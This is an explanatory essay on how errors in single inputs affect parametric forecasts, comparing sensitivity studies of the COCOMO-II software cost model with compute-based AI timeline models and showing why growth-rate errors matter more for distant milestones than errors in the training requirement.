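# Does a large error in one input dominate the error of AI timeline forecasts?

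## What the models take in, and what it means for one input to dominate

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all of a company's programming. Some forecasters simply give their judgement. Others use a formula to calculate a date from the amount of computation needed to train such a system, the amount available today, and how fast that amount grows each year. The formula makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the forecast then depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a forecaster assumes that training will take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the true figure is 10³¹ or 10³³. That input is wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand, and the question is whether an error of that size ruins the forecast.

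Software engineers have worried about a similar problem for longer. Their cost models start from a guess at a program's size, often made before any code is written. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (Mathew, Menzies and Hihn, 2016) tested how much a bad guess worsens the resulting estimate.

### Two kinds of parametric model

The cost models and the timeline models are both parametric, meaning that each is a formula with adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns a few inputs into an estimate. *Cost Estimating Methods*, part of a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a very simple example in which setting up a site costs $82,800 plus $26,500 for each workstation, so a site with 40 workstations costs $1,142,800. The two parameters come from 11 data points, covering 7 to 47 workstations. For zero workstations the formula still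 gives $82,800, even though there is nothing to set up, so GAO warns estimators to stay inside the range of the data. An AI timeline model has to go outside that range, because its purpose is to forecast a kind of system that nobody has built.

Software cost models turn a program's size, plus a set of ratings, into an amount of work. GAO's *Parametric Software Estimation* lists typical inputs: size, the ability and experience of the staff, how much old code the team can reuse, the programming language, labour rates. Many commercial tools are closed, so their users can't easily test them. COCOMO-II is open. Barry Boehm and his colleagues released it in 2000, having tuned it on 161 past projects, and its equation is:

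effort = *a* × (product of 17 effort multipliers) × KLOC^(*b* + 0.01 × sum of 5 scale factors)

KLOC is the program's size in thousands of lines of code, and effort is measured in months of one person's work. The numbers *a* and *b* default to 2.94 and 0.91, but a company can adjust them to fit its own records. Effort multipliers are ratings, such as programmer capability or required reliability, that each raise or lower the estimate by a fixed percentage. Scale factors, such as how well the team works together, are part of the exponent, so they matter more for big programs than for small ones. With every rating in the middle, the exponent is about 1.10, and a program of 100,000 lines needs roughly 465 months of work. If the programmers have the lowest capability rating, the formula multiplies that estimate by 1.34, raising it to about 620 months.

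Compute-based AI timeline models use computation ("compute") in place of program size. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts Nvidia's H100 chip at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 3,000 of these chips a year. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A thousandfold error is 3 OOMs, and growth of 0.5 OOM a year means multiplying by about 3.2 every year.

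Raw FLOP don't account for the better training methods that researchers keep finding, which let the same hardware achieve more than it used to. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as the gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute.) Estimates of it differ a good deal. The studies that *GATE* cites estimate that the requirement halves every 9 to 16 months, or falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a group that tests AI systems, starts from a factor of five a year.

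Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with algorithms ten times as efficient as the reference year's, counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The efficiency gain is how much less computation a new algorithm needs to reach the same performance, so it depends on the chosen measure of performance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges this in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

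The last input is the training requirement, the effective compute that a model assumes is needed to reach a given milestone. In *GATE* the milestone is a system able to do essentially all the tasks in the economy. Forecasters can't measure this requirement in advance, so they have to infer it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using brain comparisons. It infers the requirement by extrapolating measured performance up to the Automated Coder (AC), its milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI for coding.

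Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has four parts: the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the availability and cost of compute. Investment and cost together determine the amount of physical computation, which algorithmic progress converts into effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. More elaborate models also include AI speeding up the research before then.

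Data is missing from that list, even though AI systems learn from it. *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data. The AI Futures Project's model has no separate term for data either. It implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with algorithmic progress, and one of the forecasters, Eli, guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen the timelines a bit (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*). In these models, a mistake about data can therefore only appear as an error in another input, either the rate of algorithmic progress or the training requirement. Testing the listed inputs one by one would not identify data as the source.

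### Perturbing a model

The usual way to find out how much a wrong input matters is to make the input wrong on purpose. A Monte Carlo perturbation does this many times over, with random numbers:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain input, and say how likely the values inside it are. Analysts often use a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls away in a straight line on both sides.
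2. Draw one value at random for each input.
3. Run the model with those values and write down the output.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Compare the outputs, either with one another, to see how widely they spread, or with a known true answer, to see how far off they are.

Most of the judgement goes into step 1. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* notes that the ranges experts supply tend to cover only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes, so some estimators widen them.

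METR's note applies this procedure to AI. Its model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's has 33. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, chose triangular distributions for his assumptions, based mostly on other models and on asking around. His graphs show 40 of the resulting trajectories. He then varied one parameter at a time, setting it to a series of values and recording the median date for each while all the others varied as before.

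Mathew and colleagues altered only the size estimate and left the other COCOMO-II inputs alone. Because their projects had finished, they could compare each perturbed estimate with the effort the project really took. AI forecasters can't do this for a milestone still in the future, so step 5 can only compare forecasts with other forecasts, which measures how much a model's output moves but not how wrong it is.

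### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who say one input dominates a forecast can mean at least three substantively different things.

**An input can dominate by moving the central estimate most.** To test for this, an analyst starts with the best guess for every input, changes one, and sees how far the answer shifts. GAO's *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis* describes this procedure for cost estimates. The analyst re-estimates the cost with each factor in turn at two set values, holding the rest constant, then compares the results to see which factor mattered most. The method is simple and very common, but *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) dismisses the outcome as "a perfunctory test of the robustness of the model predictions".

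**It has the largest share of variance.** Here all the inputs vary at once, and the question is how much of the spread in the output comes from each. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the standard definition, the first-order Sobol' index:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index, we fix input *X*ᵢ at some value and average the output *Y* over all the other inputs. The index is the variance of that average as *X*ᵢ changes, divided by the total variance of *Y*. It is also the fraction of the total variance that would disappear, on average, if you learned the true value of *X*ᵢ. A second index, the total-order index, adds the effects that *X*ᵢ has only in combination with other inputs. The definition assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which is a big assumption for AI forecasts.

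**The input explains the actual miss.** This can be tested only after the event, by comparing the forecast with what happened and finding the input that was wrong. It is the meaning most people care about and the hardest to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check against.

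A small invented forecast shows how much these can differ. Suppose the training requirement is 6 OOMs above today's effective compute. Physical compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and algorithms add 0.4, so effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year and the milestone is 6 years off. The forecaster gives each input a range and treats every value inside it as equally likely. She is fairly sure about the distance to the requirement and the growth of physical compute, but not at all sure about algorithms. The last column shows the values a historian later finds.

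| Input | Best guess | Delay if the guess is 20% too favourable | Range | Share of variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the requirement | 6 OOMs | 1.2 years | 5.5 to 6.5 | about 6% | 6 |
| Growth of compute | 0.6 OOM a year | 0.8 years | 0.5 to 0.7 | about 10% | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.4 OOM a year | 0.5 years | 0.1 to 0.7 | about 83% | 0.4 |

Each of the three inputs in this example dominates in a different sense, and only in that sense. Changing the distance to the milestone by 20 percent moves the forecast more than changing either of the other inputs by 20 percent. In the simulation, algorithmic progress accounts for nearly all the spread in the forecast because its range is so wide, and the inputs in combination account for the remaining 1 percent or so. Compute accounts for all of the forecast's actual error, because the milestone arrives after 4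 years instead of 6 when compute grows almost twice as fast as the forecaster expected.

Even the simplest of the three tests depends on how much the forecaster changes each input. Twenty percent of 6 OOMs is 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 16 in actual FLOP, so it's debatable whether the changes in the table are "equal". If the forecaster had instead moved each input across its full range, as GAO suggests, algorithmic progress would have dominated on that test too, with a swing of 4 years against 1 for the distance. A claim that one input dominates therefore means little without the size of the change.

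### Scatter and one-sided mistakes

Perturbing an input also involves an assumption about what kind of mistakes people make. Mathew and colleagues multiplied each size estimate by a random factor centred on one, so the altered sizes fell above the original about as often as below it, and random errors like these can cancel. If a budget has 16 items, each typically $10,000 too high or too low at random, the total will typically be wrong by about $40,000, because independent errors add up with the square root of their number. If an optimist instead sets all 16 items $10,000 too low, the errors don't cancel. The total is short by $160,000, and each further item set too low increases the shortfall.

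In cost estimation, errors often fall more on one side than the other. GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* notes that the average of the simulated costs is usually above the median, because overruns are more likely than savings. In GAO's worked example, a programme to buy 32 drones, the most likely costs of all the parts add up to $2.47 billion. The software will most likely cost $35.5 million per aircraft, but it could cost about $3 million less or $17 million more, and the costs of most other parts also have more room to rise than to fall. In the simulation, the median total cost is $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less is only about 15 percent.

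The simulation showed that lean because the analysts had built it into the ranges. If they had centered every range on the most likely value, the median would have been close to $2.47 billion and the budget would have looked adequate. The invented AI forecast has a worse version of the same weakness. Its range for compute growth stopped at 0.7 OOMs a year, but compute grew by 1.1, so even a million runs would not have drawn the true value.

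Random errors can also cancel only if there are several of them. A company that estimates a hundred software projects a year can tolerate large random errors in each estimate, as long as the overestimates roughly offset the underestimates. Someone forecasting when a single AI milestone will arrive gets only one date. Even if the input errors would cancel on average, they may happen to push that date in the same direction, and there are no other forecasts to offset the result.

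## Perturbation experiments on software cost models

Cost analysts usually treat a program's size as the most important input to an estimate. *A Probabilistic Method for Predicting Software Code Growth* calls size "the single most influential independent variable" and adds that estimators need it at a time of "minimum knowledge, maximum uncertainty, and hysterical optimism". Mathew and colleagues thought the worry about size errors was exaggerated. They argued that if a bad size guess does little harm, one of the main objections to using cost models disappears, even for experimental software whose size nobody can predict.

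Two earlier results had made them suspicious. In a 2009 study by some of the same authors, COCOMO's errors reportedly grew by only 20 to 25% when the inputs varied at random, including sizes that varied by factors of 1.5 to 10. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. An earlier version of the study, *Accurate Estimates Without Calibration?* (Menzies, Williams and colleagues, 2008), compared two ways of estimating the same simulated projects. One method tuned *a* and *b* to past data, while the other left them free and narrowed down the project's characteristics instead. The median gap between the two estimates was 20 to 26%. The simulated projects varied widely in size, in one case from 7,000 to 418,000 lines, but neither method used a wrong size.

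The other result, from 2012, seems to be the one that Kocaguneli, Menzies and colleagues reported in *Size doesn't matter?* They deleted size from 13 datasets. Two standard estimation methods got worse, but a third, which chose past projects for comparison more carefully, made up for the missing sizes in 11 of the 13. Its inventors still recommend using size when it's available. An estimator who knows the size is missing is also in a different position from one who trusts a wrong figure.

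### How wrong early size estimates are

To pick a realistic amount of error, Mathew and colleagues looked for projects with both an early size estimate and a final size. They found 50 US defence projects, which Jones and Hardin (2007) had analysed in *Software Code Growth*, and 14 projects from NASA's deep-space missions. All 50 defence estimates and 13 of the 14 NASA estimates fell within 100% of the final size. The other NASA project ended up 236% larger than predicted. Mathew and colleagues therefore chose to test errors within ±100%.

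The errors in the defence data are mostly underestimates, though. Jones and Hardin report that the average size grew 23%, from an early estimate of 154,125 lines to a final 189,234. The median grew 49%, from 30,227 lines to 45,034. Nearly all of the growth was in newly written code, while the amount of reused code hardly changed on average.

In the formula that Jones and Hardin fitted to these projects, new code always grows, by 14.5% if the software is simple and by 58% if it is difficult. Almost half of the 50 projects were difficult. Actual sizes also vary around the expected growth. Even after correcting for that growth, Jones and Hardin estimate a one-in-five chance that a project will exceed the corrected size by more than 28%. Errors in size estimates therefore have a predictable part, which makes most estimates too low, and a random part. The 2016 experiment tested only random errors.

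### The experiment

Mathew and colleagues used COCOMO-II partly because its equation is public and partly because they expected it to be especially sensitive to errors in the size estimate. In that equation, *b* and the scale factors set the exponent on size, while *a* and the effort multipliers change the estimate by the same percentage at any size. An exponent above 1 means that each line of a large program takes more effort than each line of a small one. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* attributes this to the extra communication in larger teams and the work of integrating more parts.

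The authors multiplied each project's KLOC by

(1 − *n*) + 2 × *n* × *r*

where *n* is the noise level and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. With *n* at 0.2, the altered size falls somewhere between 80% and 120% of the original. They raised *n* in steps of 0.2 up to 1, where the altered size can be anything from zero to double the original, with every value equally likely. This is the "±100%" condition, but 100% is the limit of the error. The average error is 50%.

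They repeated this 100 times at each noise level and compared the estimates with the projects' real effort. The data covered 265 projects in four sets. COC81 contains 63 projects from the 1970s, which Boehm published with the original COCOMO in 1981. NASA93 has 92 NASA projects from around the early 1990s, COC05 has 93 projects up to 2005, and NASA10 has 17 NASA projects up to 2010.

Their standardized error is the size of an estimate's miss as a percentage of the average miss from a random guess, which uses the effort of another project picked at random. It is not the percentage by which the estimate misses the actual effort. A score of 100 is as bad as random guessing, and 0 is perfect.

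*Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) includes the NASA10 data, in which the project that needed the least work had 105,000 lines and took 320 months. Suppose the model had predicted 480 months, which is 160 months, or 50%, too high. Other projects took up to 3,292 months, so the figure for a project picked at random would differ from 480 by about 694 months on average. The standardized error is 160 divided by 694, or 23%. A 50% miss on a small project gets this fairly good score because the projects in the set differ so much.

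The table gives each dataset's median standardized error with the recorded sizes and with sizes up to 100% wrong. It also gives the spread across the 100 runs, meaning the width of the middle half of the results.

| Dataset | Error, recorded sizes | Error, sizes up to 100% wrong | Spread, recorded sizes | Spread, sizes up to 100% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA10 | 43 | 68 | 1 | 49 |
| COC05 | 13 | 26 | 1 | 30 |
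| NASA93 | 14 | 27 | 1 | 19 |
| COC81 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that size errors of up to ±100% "lead to estimate errors of only ± 25%" and that the increases were not statistically significant.

### Reading the results again

The paper's tables contradict the second of those claims. The paper ranks the noise levels with a procedure that gives a worse rank only if the difference passes a test at 99% confidence and is more than a "small" effect. According to the text, every noise level got rank 1. In the tables, the noisier runs have rank 2 in all four datasets, starting at ±60% noise in three of them and at ±80% in NASA93. The tables therefore show a significant increase in error in every dataset. The text also mentions spreads of 59 and 71 points, but the largest spread in the tables is 49. Perhaps the text describes an earlier run of the experiment.

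The errors rose by 25, 13, 13 and 5 points. In relative terms, the error rose by 58% in NASA10, about doubled in COC05 and NASA93, and nearly tripled in COC81. The paper calls the 5-point rise in COC81 very small, but the model's error there was only 3 to begin with. COC81 was an easy test because its projects are among those Boehm used to tune COCOMO-II.

The 25% figure is the rise in standardized error in NASA10, not the change in a project's estimate when its size is doubled. For a project with average ratings, random errors of up to 100% in size change the estimate by 54% on average. Most of that change doesn't show up in the standardized error because it is measured relative to the differences between projects. The 54% is more relevant to a manager who has to staff one particular project.

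Mathew and colleagues also infer from the spread in the results that factors other than size must control the error, because the rise in error was usually smaller than that spread. But the wrong sizes caused the spread. With the recorded sizes, it was 1 point or less, because only the random picks in the score changed from run to run. It reached 49 points in NASA10 only after the researchers added noise to the sizes.

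The other 2016 paper offers better support for their view. Menzies and colleagues used the same four datasets and a very similar error score to test estimates that used a project's size and ignored all 22 ratings. They estimated a project's effort from the past project nearest in size, or from a weighted average of the nearest three. Depending on the method, the errors were 47 or 75 in NASA10, 21 or 22 in COC05, 23 or 35 in NASA93, and 14 or 19 in COC81.

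Those errors are close to the ones Mathew and colleagues got from full ratings and very noisy sizes, except in COC81, where ignoring the ratings raised the error much more than noisy sizes did. The comparison is rough because looking up a similar project is a different method from running the COCOMO-II equation, but it suggests that losing all the ratings raises the error about as much as getting the sizes badly wrong. Size is still an important input, since it takes all 22 ratings together to match its effect.

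### Errors that all go the same way

The experiment can't show what a consistent underestimate of size would do, because its noise was centred on the recorded size. With average ratings, random size errors of up to 100% leave the average estimate only about 2% too high.

Suppose instead that all of a company's projects are difficult, and that each grows by 58%, the growth Jones and Hardin found for difficult new code. If the company enters the early sizes into COCOMO-II, every estimate will be about 40% too low, and so will the total.

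An estimator can correct for this if the growth is predictable. GAO's *Estimating Software Size* recommends adding the expected growth to the size estimate before running any uncertainty analysis. After that correction, the remaining error looks more like the noise that Mathew and colleagues tested. Their result therefore applies best to an organisation that keeps and uses records of its past size errors. It's less reassuring for one estimating a new kind of program with no record of how wrong its estimates tend to be.

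### The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest

To explain why size errors matter so little, Mathew and colleagues turn to the equation itself. They ask how far apart two COCOMO-II estimates can be for programs of the same size. If a project gets the most favourable rating on everything, the estimate is 0.057 × KLOC^0.97. With the least favourable ratings, and the highest value of *b* that they found in past work, it is 115.6 × KLOC^1.71. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives

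largest ÷ smallest = 2028 × KLOC^0.74

For a program of 100,000 lines, this comes to about 61,000. The paper interprets 2028 as the influence of the effort multipliers and the modest exponent of 0.74 as a sign that size matters less. It concludes that errors in the multipliers can change the estimate more than errors in size.

The formula can't support that conclusion because both estimates use the same KLOC, so it contains no error in size. The term KLOC^0.74 describes how much more the choice of exponent matters in a large program than in a small one. The effect of a wrong size is the estimate for the wrong size divided by the estimate for the right one. If the size is wrong by a factor *k*, the estimate is wrong by a factor of *k*^*E*, where the exponent *E* is about 1.10 for a project with average ratings.

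The comparison is therefore between the full range of every other input and an unstated error in size. The figure of 2028 applies to an estimator who gives a project the worst possible rating on all 17 multipliers when it deserves the best on all of them. No competent estimator would do that. A size error would have to be roughly a thousandfold to have the same effect, and software estimators don't make errors that large either.

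Part of the ratio also comes from mixing different versions of the model. The highest value of *b*, 1.394 against the default of 0.91, comes from a thesis by Daniel Baker, who repeatedly refitted COCOMO to NASA projects and found that high values of *b* went with low values of *a*. An estimator using one version doesn't face this whole range. When Menzies and colleagues derived the same kind of ratio with *b* fixed, they got 856 × KLOC^0.25, which is about 2,700 at 100,000 lines instead of 61,000.

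Mathew and colleagues repeatedly describe effort as growing exponentially with size, but COCOMO-II is a power law. This confusion makes the small effect of size errors look surprising. In an exponential formula, size would be in the exponent, and every additional 50,000 lines would multiply effort by the same factor. In COCOMO-II, doubling the size multiplies effort by about 2.14, whether the program has 50,000 lines or 500,000 to begin with. They report as a finding that their estimates grew "much less than exponentially", which is true of any power law.

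With an exponent of 1.10, an error in size produces a slightly larger proportional error in the estimate. An exponential relationship would enlarge the error much more.

### One project, changed one input at a time

The relative importance of size and ratings is easier to judge from a single project. The comparison below uses the earlier example, a program of 100,000 lines with every rating in the middle. A "worse" rating is one that raises the estimate.

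| Change | Estimate in months | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 1 |
| Size doubled to 200,000 lines | 997 | 2.14 |
| Analyst capability one step worse | 554 | 1.19 |
| Team cohesion one step worse | 489 | 1.05 |
| All six ratings of the staff one step worse | 932 | 2.00 |
| All 17 effort multipliers one step worse | about 2,950 | 6.3 |

Moving analyst capability one step from the middle rating adds 19% to the estimate, and no other single step from the middle changes it more. Doubling the software's size adds 114%. An estimator would have to misjudge the ability of the analysts and programmers, staff turnover and three kinds of experience, all in the same direction, to cause an error nearly as large.

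The last row shows how Mathew and colleagues could still be right about the other inputs taken together. One-step errors in all seventeen effort multipliers outweigh one large error in size if they all push the estimate in the same direction. If the direction of each error is random and independent of the others, many of them cancel, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Overestimating size by 50%, the average error in the ±100% condition, has about the same effect.

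How fair this is depends on whether people misjudge ratings by about one step. The experiment provides no evidence on that because it never changed the ratings. A team that has never worked together may well misjudge several ratings by two steps.

### Studies that found size the most important input

Musilek, Pedrycz and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about COCOMO's sensitivity in *On the sensitivity of the COCOMO II software cost estimation model* (2002). They used three methods so that their findings would not depend on the quirks of one. They analysed the equation mathematically, ran a Monte Carlo simulation, and calculated how imprecision in several inputs combines in the output (error propagation). The results of the mathematical analysis and the simulation agreed closely, and both showed that the model is most sensitive to imprecision in size. Error propagation, which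 the researchers consider the most useful method in practice, also showed that the model is very sensitive to size.

*Error Propagation in Software Measurement & Estimation* (Santillo, 2014) applies the third method to a simplified COCOMO equation, effort = *A* × size^*B*. The example program measures 1,000 function points (a unit of size based on what the software does), give or take 20%. *A* is 10, give or take 10%, and *B* is 1.10, give or take 0.01. The estimated effort is about 20,000 hours, with a calculated uncertainty of 25%.

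By Santillo's figures, the uncertainty in size alone would make the estimate uncertain by 22%, compared with 10% for *A* and about 7% for *B*. Size therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the combined variance. He then adds seven ratings, each uncertain by about 5%, and gives a new total uncertainty of 36%. That looks too high, since his own rule for combining independent errors gives about 29%. With the lower figure, the seven ratings together still contribute less than size does.

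Wagner (2007), in *An Approach to Global Sensitivity Analysis*, measured shares of variance directly. He took data on 60 NASA projects and the older version of COCOMO, which has 15 effort multipliers. From the data he worked out how often each rating occurred and how the sizes were distributed, and then generated 100,000 artificial projects with the same pattern. Size alone caused 59% of the variance in estimated effort. The exponent *b* caused almost 5%, and no other input reached 1%. Once Wagner included the effects that an input has only in combination with others, the share for size rose to 87%. The other inputs then had between 12 and 26% each, because in a formula that multiplies everything together, a change in one input alters the effect of all the rest. (These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

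Wagner's percentages don't measure the effects of estimation errors. Size varies in his analysis because NASA builds both small and large programs. In the distribution he fitted, the smallest tenth of projects have fewer than about 8,000 lines, and the largest tenth have more than about 177,000. Even if NASA knew every program's size exactly, size would still explain most of the differences in effort.

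Wagner concludes that size is the input most worth measuring precisely. That follows only if estimators are about as unsure of a project's size as they would be if they knew only that it was a NASA project, and they usually know more than that.

### How these findings fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different quantities. Musilek and colleagues asked how strongly the estimate responds when the size is imprecise. Wagner asked how much of the variation in effort across many projects comes from size. Mathew and colleagues asked how much further the estimates get from the real effort when someone adds size errors to a model that already has other errors.

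An input can account for a large share of the variance and still add little to the total error. Suppose a model given perfect sizes typically misses by 40%, because its ratings are rough and no equation captures everything about a project. Size errors that would cause a 30% miss alone then raise the total to 50% if they are independent of the other errors, because independent errors combine through their squares. The size errors add only 10 percentage points to the miss, but they account for 36% of the variance in the final error, and correcting all the other faults would still leave a miss of 30%.

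The four datasets show some sign that a poor model can hide errors in its inputs. The relative rise in error was smallest in NASA10, where the model was least accurate to begin with. Size noise of up to ±40% made no visible difference there, with a median error of 41 against 43 without noise. The relative rise was largest in COC81, where the model was most accurate. Improving the rest of the model would therefore make the same size errors more noticeable.

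The studies still differ on what an estimator should do. Mathew and colleagues recommend collecting better information about factors other than size. In Santillo's example, most of the uncertainty would remain unless the estimator measured size better. The right choice depends on how uncertain each input is in the organisation concerned, and an estimator can't learn that from an equation.

### When a large input error adds little

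The 2016 result holds most clearly when the other errors in the estimate are already large and are unrelated to the error in size. The errors can be related if, for example, an optimistic manager underestimates the size of a program and also overrates the programmers, since both mistakes lower the estimate. The experiment excluded this possibility because its size errors were generated at random.

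The errors also have to stay within the range that Mathew and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that their study would need repeating if size errors beyond 100% proved common. But the USC Center for Software Engineering warns in its manual that very early in a project the nature of the product may be uncertain by a factor of 4. A fourfold overestimate of size makes the COCOMO-II estimate about 4.6 times too high. AI forecasters can be wrong about the training requirement by a factor of a thousand, and none of these experiments covers an error that large.

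The spread of the errors grew far more than the median error did, so the result is also less reassuring for someone who needs one particular estimate to be right.

How much an input error affects the estimate depends on the formula. In COCOMO-II, an error in size produces a nearly proportional error in the estimate. Size errors have less effect in some other methods. Mathew and colleagues point out that methods based on similar past projects often scale every characteristic from 0 to 1, so size becomes one of typically about ten characteristics. But if a formula compounds an uncertain growth rate over many years, a modest error in that rate can become a very large error in the result.

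## How an input error reaches the forecast date

Unlike COCOMO-II, a compute-based forecast depends on a growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post about Cotra's 2020 report, describes the calculation as "simple division" of the computation still needed by the speed at which computation grows. An error in the amount needed affects the forecast date quite differently from an error in the speed.

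### From a gap to a date

Effective compute is the product of spending, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows by a constant factor every year, so does the product. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate yearly factors of 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for hardware, and 3 for algorithms. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10.

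Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A factor of 2.5 is 0.40 OOM, 1.5 is 0.18 and 3 is 0.48, so effective compute grows by about 1.05 OOMs a year. In general:

*g* = growth in spending + growth in computation per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency

with everything in OOMs a year. Now let *E* be today's effective compute and *R* the training requirement. After *t* years, effective compute is *E* × 10^(*gt*). The milestone arrives after *T* years, when this equals *R*:

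*E* × 10^(*gT*) = *R*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *gT* = log *R* − log *E*. The right-hand side is the gap *G*, the number of OOMs between today's effective compute and the requirement, so

*T* = *G* / *g*

The requirement affects the date only through its logarithm, so each extra factor of ten adds 1 to *G* and 1/*g* years to the forecast, whether the requirement started at 10²⁵ or 10⁴⁰. Cotra's six estimates of the requirement run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of her report, expresses surprise that such enormous uncertainty seemed to matter so little, and raises the possibility that this is suspicious. Arithmetic explains some of it, because at a steady 0.6 OOM a year even the full 17 OOMs take only 28 years to cross.

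### Level errors and rate errors

A level error is a mistake about a fixed quantity, such as the training requirement or today's effective compute. If the true gap is *G* + Δ*G*, the milestone arrives later than forecast by

(*G* + Δ*G*)/*g* − *G*/*g* = Δ*G*/*g*

*G* has dropped out, so the delay is the same number of years for a near milestone as for a distant one.

A rate error is a mistake about how fast a quantity grows each year. If growth is really *g* + δ, the milestone arrives earlier than forecast by

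*G*/*g* − *G*/(*g* + δ)

which equals *G*δ / (*g*(*g* + δ)). Here *G* stays in, and a milestone four times as far away makes the error four times as large.

In an invented forecast, physical compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year and algorithms add 0.2, so *g* is 0.6. The table gives the years until a distant milestone, 12 OOMs away, and a near one, 3 OOMs away. Only one input changes in each row.

| What turns out to be true | Distant milestone (12 OOMs) | Near milestone (3 OOMs) |
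|---|---|---|
| The forecast was right | 20 years | 5 years |
| The requirement is 10 times higher | 21.7 years | 6.7 years |
| The requirement is 1,000 times higher | 25 years | 10 years |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast (0.4 OOM a year) | 15 years | 3.75 years |

For the distant milestone, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 5 years, as does a twofold error in algorithmic growth. For the near milestone, the thousandfold error still moves the date by 5 years, enough to double the wait, but the twofold error moves it by only 1.25 years.

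When growth is faster, an error in the level of an input moves the forecast date less. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues use, 1 order of magnitude a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 3 years instead of 5.

Events can also rule out some level errors. If the requirement in the near case were a thousand times lower than the forecaster thinks, the milestone would already have happened. Cotra's lowest estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, and it was only about ten times what GPT-3 had needed. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer pointed out that if that were enough, OpenAI should have built human-level AI by accident while working on GPT-3's successor.

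Errors in different rates add together before the division, so they can cancel. The same reviewer changed several of Cotra's assumptions at once. He assumed that the computation needed would halve every 1.5 years instead of every 2 to 3, because algorithms would improve faster, and that the price of computation would halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. He also lowered the maximum spending and changed the weights on the six estimates. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But the two rate changes pushed the date in opposite directions, so we can't infer from the small total how much either would have moved it alone.

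### The break-even

A level error and a rate error move the date equally far when

Δ*G*/*g* = *G*/*g* − *G*/(*g* + δ)

Multiplying through by *g* and simplifying gives

Δ*G* = *G*δ / (*g* + δ)

The fraction δ/(*g* + δ) is the share of the true growth that the forecaster missed. In the invented example, true growth was 0.8 and the forecaster expected 0.6, so she missed a quarter of it. A level error has to be a quarter of the gap to shift the forecast date by the same amount. That is 3 OOMs, or a factor of 1,000, for the distant milestone and 0.75 OOM, or a factor of about 5.6, for the near one. Forecasters can easily be wrong about a training requirement by a factor of 5.6.

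Rates therefore matter most for distant milestones and levels for near ones. Cotra's forecast had about 12 OOMs to cross, and Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice between her brain-based requirements "doesn't register much" next to algorithmic progress, which it considers the source of most of the forecast's error. Three of those requirements are 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP. At 0.6 OOM a year, moving from one to the next changes the date by 5 years, and moving from the lowest to the highest changes it by 10, so the choice isn't negligible. It mattered little to Cotra's final answer partly because she averaged over all of her estimates, and the high ones offset the low ones.

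There is evidence from other technologies that rate errors grow with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost follows a steady trend plus random shocks, and that the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who estimates the trend from the last *m* years and projects it τ years ahead then has a typical squared error proportional to

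τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from a misjudged rate. With ten years of data, the misjudged rate accounts for a third of the squared error in a forecast 5 years ahead (2.5 out of 7.5) and two thirds in a forecast 20 years ahead (40 out of 60).

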